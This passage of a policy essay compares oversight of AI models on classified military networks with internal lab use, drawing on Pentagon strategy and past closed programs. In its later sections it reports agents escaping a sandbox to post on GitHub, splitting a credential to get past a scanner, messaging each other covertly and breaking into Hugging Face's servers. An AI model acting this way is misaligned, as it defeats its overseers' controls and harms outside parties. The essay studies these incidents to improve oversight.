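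Tests for ordinary errors may be limited mainly by the time people have to check the results. If an analyst needs five minutes to check one summary against its source, then 3,000 summaries take 250 hours. Ten analysts could finish in under a week, so the Pentagon could easily run a test of this size. The test for one failure in 100,000 would take the same ten people more than a year, unless software could do most of the checking.

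Realism is harder to achieve, and Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that it is difficult to build a test that a model won't recognize. Measuring a model's capabilities is much easier than measuring how it will behave. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which describes British tests of three Anthropic models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company, calls misalignment tests "still nascent".

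The idea has some support inside the services. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for program managers, Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, proposes that operational testing include adversarial tests, in which people try to make a system fail. It isn't publicly known whether the Pentagon has adopted Apollo's plan, though Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) repeated the plan's main points when the 2026 defense act passed. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit if governments ordered more evaluations, but that doesn't weaken the case for setting a pass mark in advance.

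Apollo's staff later suggested a second safeguard for models that pass testing. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that agencies should treat a model with access to secret networks as they treat employees who might betray their trust. Because a clearance investigation can miss a spy, an agency also limits what each employee can open and watches for unusual behavior. The same measures could contain a misaligned model that the tests had missed, though they wouldn't catch a careless summary.

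### A strategy built for speed

Three months after Apollo's first memorandum, the Pentagon adopted opposing priorities. On January 9, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy, signed by Hegseth, that treats slowness as the greater risk. The strategy directs officials to arrange for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers.

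The strategy lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". A new board that meets monthly may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Only Congress can change the law on the test director's office, but if the Pentagon had adopted Apollo's plan, most of it would have been internal policy that the board could waive.

In his memo, Hegseth also asks for monthly reports on how fast projects deploy AI. He orders measures of usage and "mission impact", which will largely decide which projects keep their funding, but no comparable measure of errors. A program manager who spends an extra month on testing would look slower in the reports and might get no credit for the errors the testing prevented.

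The case for speed is reasonable. An army that tests a model for two years may go to war with one that its enemy surpassed long ago, and old models have faults that newer ones lack. The strategy also calls for operators to give feedback "within days not years" and for developers to push updates quickly. If that happened, the officer with the missing bridge might get a fixed model in weeks. The 30-day target would also keep classified copies close to the public version, so agencies could use what the public learns about it.

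But the two goals compete for time. If a new model has to be in use within 30 days of its release, the agency has to install it, test it in controlled conditions, test it again with real users and send any problems back before then. Ten analysts can check 3,000 summaries in that time, but they can't also watch how a headquarters uses the model over a full exercise. The process starts again with the next release. The Pentagon has often missed its target, as it did with the launch of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, so testers may have had more time than the strategy allows.

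### Closed programs that worked

The Navy's nuclear propulsion program is the best evidence that secret work can be safe. It has designed and overseen hundreds of reactors since the 1950s. Most of the technical details are secret, and civilian regulators review new designs but do not license them. By 2003 the program counted more than 5,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of a space shuttle, studied the Navy's nuclear reactor program as a model for NASA. It found that the program's leaders ask for bad news and minority opinions. If nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers have to examine it more critically themselves. Under rules that became law in the 1980s, the director normally serves for eight years, long enough to outlast most of the officials who might want a shortcut. The director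 also has authority over design, training and operation.

A second program, SUBSAFE, protects submarines against flooding. The Navy created it in 1963 after the submarine *Thresher* sank that April with 129 people aboard. In October 2003 a Navy admiral told the House Science Committee that 16 submarines had sunk outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Since SUBSAFE began, the Navy had lost only one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

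SUBSAFE requires documentary proof for the parts that keep water out or help the submarine surface in an emergency. If a pipe joint needs a certain strength, the builder must keep a record of the test that measured it and cannot rely on an experienced welder's assurance. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, describes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) how the Navy also divides power. The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only among designs that an independent technical authority has accepted, and a separate safety office checks compliance.

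Even this program missed a long deception. According to the Justice Department, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma falsified strength tests on steel for Navy submarines from 1985 until 2017. A colleague discovered the fraud after noticing altered records. No submarine is known to have sunk because of the bad steel, perhaps because the designs had generous safety margins.

The submarine programs are also a selective sample. American nuclear weapons plants operated under similar secrecy and contaminated land and water for decades. The Navy's reactors show that a secret program can be safe, but they do not show that secrecy makes it safer. The public also played a part, because it knew that the *Thresher* had sunk and the Navy had to answer for the loss, although much of the Navy's inquiry stayed secret for more than half a century.

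Military air-accident investigations are a different kind of closed system. After a serious crash, an Air Force safety board promises witnesses that it will keep their statements confidential and that nobody will use them for punishment, so a mechanic can admit that he skipped a step. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Freedom of Information Act doesn't force the Air Force to release such statements. The public can usually still learn about the crash, because a separate board investigates it and publishes a report.

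The Air Force had dozens of major accidents per 100,000 flying hours in the late 1940s and has had about one or two in recent decades. Better aircraft and training account for much of the decline, so nobody can say how much confidentiality contributed. The improvement hasn't been steady. The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety (2020), which Congress set up after a run of accidents, counted 198 deaths from military aviation mishaps between 2013 and 2018.

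A similar promise might help with AI. The analyst who wrote the report on the Chinese ship's cargo had good reason to hide that they had relied on a chatbot. If they could admit it without punishment, investigators could learn what they typed and why they believed the answer. But an air-accident board investigates an accident that people already know about, and nobody would convene a board for a dropped condition that nobody noticed.

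### Closed programs that failed

From 2006 the NSA collected records of a large share of Americans' phone calls, under orders from a secret court. The records showed who called whom and when, but not what they said. The court allowed analysts to search the records only for numbers with a reasonable, explainable link to terrorism. In January 2009 government lawyers told the court that the NSA had been breaking this rule every day. An automated system had been comparing incoming records with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the court's standard.

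Judge Reggie Walton wrote in an order of March 2, 2009, which the government declassified in 2013, that the privacy rules had been violated so often that this part of the system had "never functioned effectively". The NSA explained that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. The court had repeatedly renewed the program based on inaccurate descriptions.

The NSA had a duty to report violations, and the judge had the power to stop the agency. When he learned of the violations, he made the agency ask for approval of its searches for several months. Secret oversight did correct the problem, but it took almost three years because the court could not inspect the system itself and the people who described it did not understand it. People debated more widely whether the program should exist only after a leak in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

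The Patriot missile failed for almost the opposite reason, since people already knew about the problem and understood it. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. British investigators found that the system had classified the Tornado as a missile heading for its radar. In April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

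A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones had performed very poorly. Military exercises had shown this many times before the war, and the task force was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a thorough fix. It also criticized operating procedures that relied too much on automation and trained crews to trust the software.

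The task force's arithmetic also applies to language models. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions and the coalition had 60 Patriot units, so the units had potentially millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Even an error that was very unlikely each time could kill someone within weeks. A model that reads every intercept in a war also has many chances to make a rare mistake.

Outsiders had corrected official claims about the Patriot once before. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army said it had destroyed most of the Iraqi missiles it engaged. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, studied television footage and disputed this. In 1992, GAO found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. The Army's first assessment was far too favorable even though it had classified data and cleared experts.

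### Which conditions hold for AI models

The submarine programs met four conditions that the failures met only in part. Someone outside the chain of command responsible for cost and schedule could refuse approval. Builders had to record and report defects. Inspectors understood what they were inspecting, and designs changed slowly enough for them to learn. The court overseeing the NSA had the authority to refuse approval and a reporting rule, but it lacked technical knowledge. Testers found the Patriot's fault, but nobody with authority made the Army repair it. Five cases can't prove that these conditions are sufficient, and other differences may matter, but each failure is easy to trace to a missing condition.

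The authority to stop is the hardest condition to assess. The Pentagon can refuse a new version of Claude or stop using a model at any time, but it also wants the product, so its power to refuse isn't an independent check. The NSA and CAISSI can't block a release, because companies take part voluntarily. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that joint government guidance from October 2026 recommends outside auditors for high-risk AI tests. The guidance still leaves the decision to start or resume a test to the company's own senior leaders.

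Stopping the use of a model is also difficult in practice. Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly ordered the Pentagon to drop Anthropic's products in February 2026 and had strong motives to enforce the order, but the department did not announce that it had done so until October. A tester who wanted to withdraw a model from Maven because of its error rate would have far less power than Hegseth, and the same commanders would ask what they should use in the meantime.

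The condition that reporting be compulsory is mostly unmet, since no public rule clearly requires anyone to report an ordinary wrong answer. The Pentagon could require such reports through an internal order, and may already have done so in secret. This would be the easiest of the four conditions to meet, but a reporting rule works only if users notice the errors.

The government has some of the necessary skill. CAISI's testers found flaws in a product that OpenAI had already examined, and the NSA has excellent computer security specialists. But it has few such people for the number of systems, and the cuts at the test director's office have removed experienced staff. More staff would solve only part of the problem. A submarine inspector knows what a sound weld looks like and why a bad one breaks, whereas even a model's developer often can't explain why it dropped one condition and kept the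 next. A clever inspector with full access would therefore be closer to the NSA's engineers in 2009 than to the Navy's.

Of the conditions that help inspectors oversee submarines, stable design is the one that AI models meet least. A submarine class stays in service for decades, and what inspectors learn from the first boat helps them with the tenth. The Pentagon wants each new model soon after its public release, and good test results for the old model don't guarantee good results for the new one. If a full evaluation takes three months and a replacement arrives every four months, the agency has complete test results only for the last month it uses each model.

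Every copy of a model is identical, so a fault found in one copy is present in all of them, whereas each steel weld needs its own inspection. A deployed model like Claude Gov also stays the same until somebody replaces it, so an agency that wanted a stable design could keep the same model for a year. Testers can reuse most of their questions, so the second evaluation should cost much less than the first.

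It would give up a year of improvements, which is a large loss for a chatbot that drafts memos but perhaps a reasonable one for a model that helps choose targets. SUBSAFE makes a similar compromise by applying its inspection standard only to the parts whose failure could sink the submarine. The Pentagon could keep its 30-day target for GenAI.mil and require a long evaluation, an independent veto and compulsory error reports for the few uses in which a wrong answer might kill someone. It would first have to decide which uses those are, and they could include work that looks clerical, such as writing an intelligence summary that leads someone to send out a patrol.

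## Internal laboratory use compared with classified use

An AI company's employees usually work with a new model before anyone else does, and outsiders can't observe this use or the use of models on classified networks. When a model fails in internal use, the laboratory normally has records of the failure and engineers who can repair it, but the developer of a model on a classified network may have no records. Most of the government models we know about are public models or close relatives of them, whereas a laboratory's newest model has no public history. Classified use is therefore most similar to internal use when the model is new to the public, though even then the developer may see less than it would in its own laboratory.

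### Why internal use worries researchers

OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Stix and colleagues cite this as one of the few documented cases of internal use before release, and they expect companies to keep more of their best models to themselves. Some advanced models might never go on sale, because a company whose models can do the work of AI researchers may earn more by using them than by selling access, and because competitors can't learn from a model that is kept internal.

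These models may also run with weaker safeguards. Researchers at AI companies often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Safeguards often make a model less capable, which gives employees a reason to loosen them. A company also has less reputation at stake when no outside customers are involved. Stix and colleagues admitted in 2025 that this part of their argument was speculative, but events in 2026 have given it some support.

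An internal model may also have unusually broad access, which might let it read the company's code, start training runs or change the software that monitors its successor. Stix and colleagues examine two scenarios. In one, a company builds its next model with the help of a current model that is secretly pursuing its own goals. In the other, a few people gain enough power from internal models to threaten democratic institutions. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as "upstream" of public products because it shapes the models that everyone else gets later.

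Only part of this applies to the military. Claude Gov also refuses less than the public Claude. But a model at a headquarters normally has no part in training the next model, so its mistakes are more likely to affect an operation than to affect the next model.

### What companies might disclose

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions for developers about the models they use in their own research and infrastructure. The questions also cover models sold to the public, since those can do sensitive work inside the company too.

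The questions cover capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. A company would state, for example, whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one, how long it works without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tested if a model can fool its monitors. The public would get summaries, and regulators or auditors would get the sensitive details in confidence. The paper concedes that confidentiality can't remove the risk that regulators will dislike what they learn.

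California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't specify what information about the models those summaries must contain.

No public rule requires a similar summary for classified use, though several of the questions would also apply there. The Pentagon could probably reveal whether ChatGPT Mil runs the same model as the public ChatGPT without helping an enemy much. For a top-secret tool, even the number of users might be classified, so the answers would have to go to a congressional committee or an inspector general.

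### A model that posted its work on GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes some failures during internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. A limited group used the model inside the company under monitoring. In one evaluation, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system. OpenAI had based the evaluation on a public contest that asked entrants to submit their results on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment OpenAI had built to contain it, and posted its results on GitHub.

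OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it. Six later record entries cite it. Outsiders had therefore seen the product of an escape, presumably without knowing about the escape.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential to reach other systems' private solutions. The model got past the scanner by splitting the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembling them later. After incidents like these, OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions and added a monitor that follows the work throughout and can interrupt it. Then it restored limited access.

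This is good evidence that a developer can find and repair faults without public users, reporters or regulators. But OpenAI is the only source, and it doesn't say who first noticed the failures or when. Employees had regained access to the model several weeks before OpenAI published its account. In a small set of replayed cases, the new monitor still missed some misbehavior, all of which OpenAI judged minor.

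### The Hugging Face break-in

On the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators linked its own agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the main source for this sequence of events.

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. In many of the training runs, it gave the agents no internet access and no way to communicate. The agents still began leaving each other messages in a shared store of software, and used it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity knocked the store out of service, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the messages. Their staff fixed some security holes and rebuilt the store. Evaluations resumed, and by July 8 the agents were communicating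 and reaching the internet again.

In the evaluations, the agents had to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer, and some tasks may have had no solution. While looking for ways to cheat, agents got into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. An internal-only model carried out most of the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

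Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later, after agents had also attacked its internal network. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, ten days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers and about eight weeks after the first signs inside OpenAI.

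OpenAI ran these evaluations without the safeguards used in its public products and without the monitors that read agents' written reasoning. It later found that the public ChatGPT setup could make such attacks more than 100 times less likely. It also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, though this may be too optimistic because OpenAI made the estimate after studying the attack.

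OpenAI has since isolated risky work more strictly, and it now requires monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in training or evaluations. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also paused some training of models meant for release and was still holding back its largest planned run when it published its August report.

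OpenAI's 37-page technical report and a 91-page independent one both came out on August 26, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent six days working at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could redact any non-public information from their findings. METR also writes that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its "judgment calls", though it stands by its conclusions.

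The independent investigation did not cover how OpenAI detected and handled the problem, so OpenAI is the only source for the claim that one team saw signs in May and others didn't hear of them. The claim is fairly believable, since it makes the company look bad.

Nobody knows how common such failures are. METR had documented 44 incidents of misbehavior by agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The two counts probably use different definitions. Still, the public knows far more about failures inside laboratories in 2026 than about failures on classified networks.

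### Why harm to outsiders matters

Hugging Face could investigate and announce the break-in without asking OpenAI. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's systems, the company might have repaired the damage and never announced it, or waited to announce it until it had a complete fix. The GitHub posting also left a public trace, although OpenAI may have decided to explain it for other reasons. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic has disclosed a similar problem, in which its Claude models got out of supposedly sealed security tests and into the real systems of outside organizations.

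An air-gapped network makes this kind of disclosure less likely. An agent that escaped its sandbox there would reach other government systems, whose owners are bound by the same secrecy rules. Companies like Hugging Face would be safer, but no independent victim would be free to publish the incident. Decisions based on a model's errors could still harm people outside the network, but they would rarely know that a model was involved.

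The people running a classified network could still discover an escape. OpenAI's alert of July 19 concerned suspicious activity in its own systems, and an agency's security staff might notice similar activity in theirs. Hugging Face helped OpenAI connect the facts and made it hard to avoid a public explanation.

### Assessors inside the company

Outsiders can also learn about internal failures by working inside the laboratory. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work in a developer's offices with roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They could examine live monitoring systems, read incident reports and interview staff. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power and banking. METR tried the idea in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of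 its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier. It also points out that many risks depend on the procedures around a model. This applies to the Pentagon too, since a good acceptance test result shows little about what an agency will do when an AI agent starts behaving oddly six months later.

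The September paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. The developer could remove narrowly defined secrets from the reports but not unfavorable findings. Serious concerns would go to the developer's board and, if it failed to act, eventually to the government.

Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both promised outside evaluators employee-like access in September. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that METR had begun work. Six METR employees have offices, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

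Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs permission to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting company, for its assessments, and the two companies also run a joint business group. Some evaluators have argued that embedded assessors shouldn't have such commercial ties.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organizations, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says they will look for models' attempts to subvert oversight, including during internal use, and may publicly describe the limits of their work. If they started at once, they will finish around March 2027. Transluce, another research group, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded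 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Critics think OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, complained that assessors can't access the company's Slack messages and that only two of the organizations seem able to talk to employees. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of employee-like access. He quotes a condition that prevents Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

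Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers, so it lets outside assessors see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The same approach would suit classified work, where an agency could use assessors who hold clearances. The programs announced so far don't cover classified use. METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, and the OpenAI program focuses on training and internal use. Anthropic can't read what military users type into Claude, so even an assessor with complete access to its systems would have to work at the agency to read it.

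### The two settings side by side

The last column of the table gives a judgment about where people are more likely to find and fix an ordinary fault.

| Condition | Inside a laboratory | On a classified network | Correction is easier in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and variety of users | Up to thousands, many of them technical staff | Sometimes only a few, total unknown, with more varied work | Unclear |
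| Developer sees the logs | Usually, though nobody may read them | Not with Claude Gov; OpenAI claims some monitoring | Laboratory |
| Speed of repair | Often days or weeks | Possibly months for a new model, less for a new instruction | Laboratory |
| Outside access | A few invited assessors since 2026 | Officials and contractors with clearances | Laboratory, slightly |
| Duty and incentive to disclose | Some state duties, plus pressure from victims and lawsuits | No clear public duty for ordinary errors, and secrecy rules | Laboratory |
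| Independence of user from maker | None, since the maker is also the user | A separate customer that can reject the model | Classified network |
| Prior public exposure | Often none for the newest models | Usually a lot, less for changed variants | Classified network |
| Reach | Later AI models and the company's own systems | Intelligence, military operations and targeting | Neither |

The laboratory has the advantage on more rows, but the rows aren't equally important. Prior public exposure probably matters most for finding ordinary errors, such as a dropped condition or an invented ship, because so many people have already looked for them. The logs matter more for detecting agents that evade controls, since the public rarely uses a model with the same tools and weakened safeguards.

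A laboratory can see nearly everything its models do, but it also judges itself. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had the evidence it needed, and more logs would not have helped unless somebody had connected what the different teams knew. An independent assessor could have asked why agents were using a software store to send messages, but an assessor with little time might also have missed this.

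On a classified network, the customer wants the product but is independent of the maker, so it can reject a model without admitting that its own engineers made a mistake. However, it is poorly placed to explain what went wrong, because only the developer has the training records. OpenAI, for example, found that unauthorized communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. If the same behavior appeared in Claude on an air-gapped network, the agency would have the messages and Anthropic would have the training records, and someone would have to bring the two together.

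### An old public model on a secret network

Suppose an agency installs an unchanged copy of a chatbot that the public has used for a year. Forty analysts use it to summarize foreign reports, and the developer can't see anything they type. The model sometimes reads 4/7 as April 7 in reports where it means July 4.

People can correct this fault in two ways. The public may find it and the agency may act on the news, perhaps by telling the model how each country writes its dates. Or an analyst may notice the error and report it, and the report may reach the developer. The chances below are invented, to show how the two routes combine:

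- The public finds and publicizes the fault with a chance of 80%, and the agency then acts on it with a chance of 50%. Together that is 40%.
- The analysts notice the fault with a chance of 50%. If they do, somebody reports it with a chance of 50%, and the report reaches the developer, which repairs the fault, with a chance of 40%. Together that is 10%.

If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.6 × 0.9), or 46%. If the agency always acts on public warnings, the chance rises to 82%. The agency can therefore improve its position a great deal just by having somebody read the research and try each published fault on its own copy. (The routes aren't fully independent in practice, because a fault that is obvious to the public is usually obvious to analysts too.)

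Unlike laboratory staff using a new model internally, the analysts benefit from a year of other people's complaints, even though nobody outside will ever read the analysts' own. For a fault that appears only in classified reports, they have to rely on the second route.

### An unreleased model for one agency

Now suppose a developer supplies a new model for finding software security holes only to 40 specialists at one agency, and again can't see their work. With no public to find faults, the chance that a fault is corrected falls from 46% to 10% in this example. Even if every complaint led to a repair, the chance would be only 25%, because the specialists often don't notice or report the fault.

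The developer's own staff may have used the model first and might have found some of its faults, as OpenAI's employees did with the long-horizon model. The agency could refuse to accept the model until the developer provides a list of every serious failure seen in training and internal use. This list would be particularly valuable because no public record could replace it.

The agency might also recreate some of the conditions that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. It would run new agents with reduced safeguards on hacking tasks, some of which might be impossible. If the agents began leaving messages for each other on a shared server and the server failed, administrators might rebuild it and carry on, as OpenAI did in July. They might never learn that the developer had seen the same behavior in training. At OpenAI, the people who had seen the early signs and those who repaired the server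 at least worked for the same company.

In this arrangement, the specialists are worse off than employees at a laboratory, except for their independence and any protection the air gap gives. They would be much better off if the developer's engineers had clearances and could read the logs, which OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, as the company describes it, may allow. The engineers could then recognize a problem from training, and the agency could stop using the model even if the developer wanted to continue.
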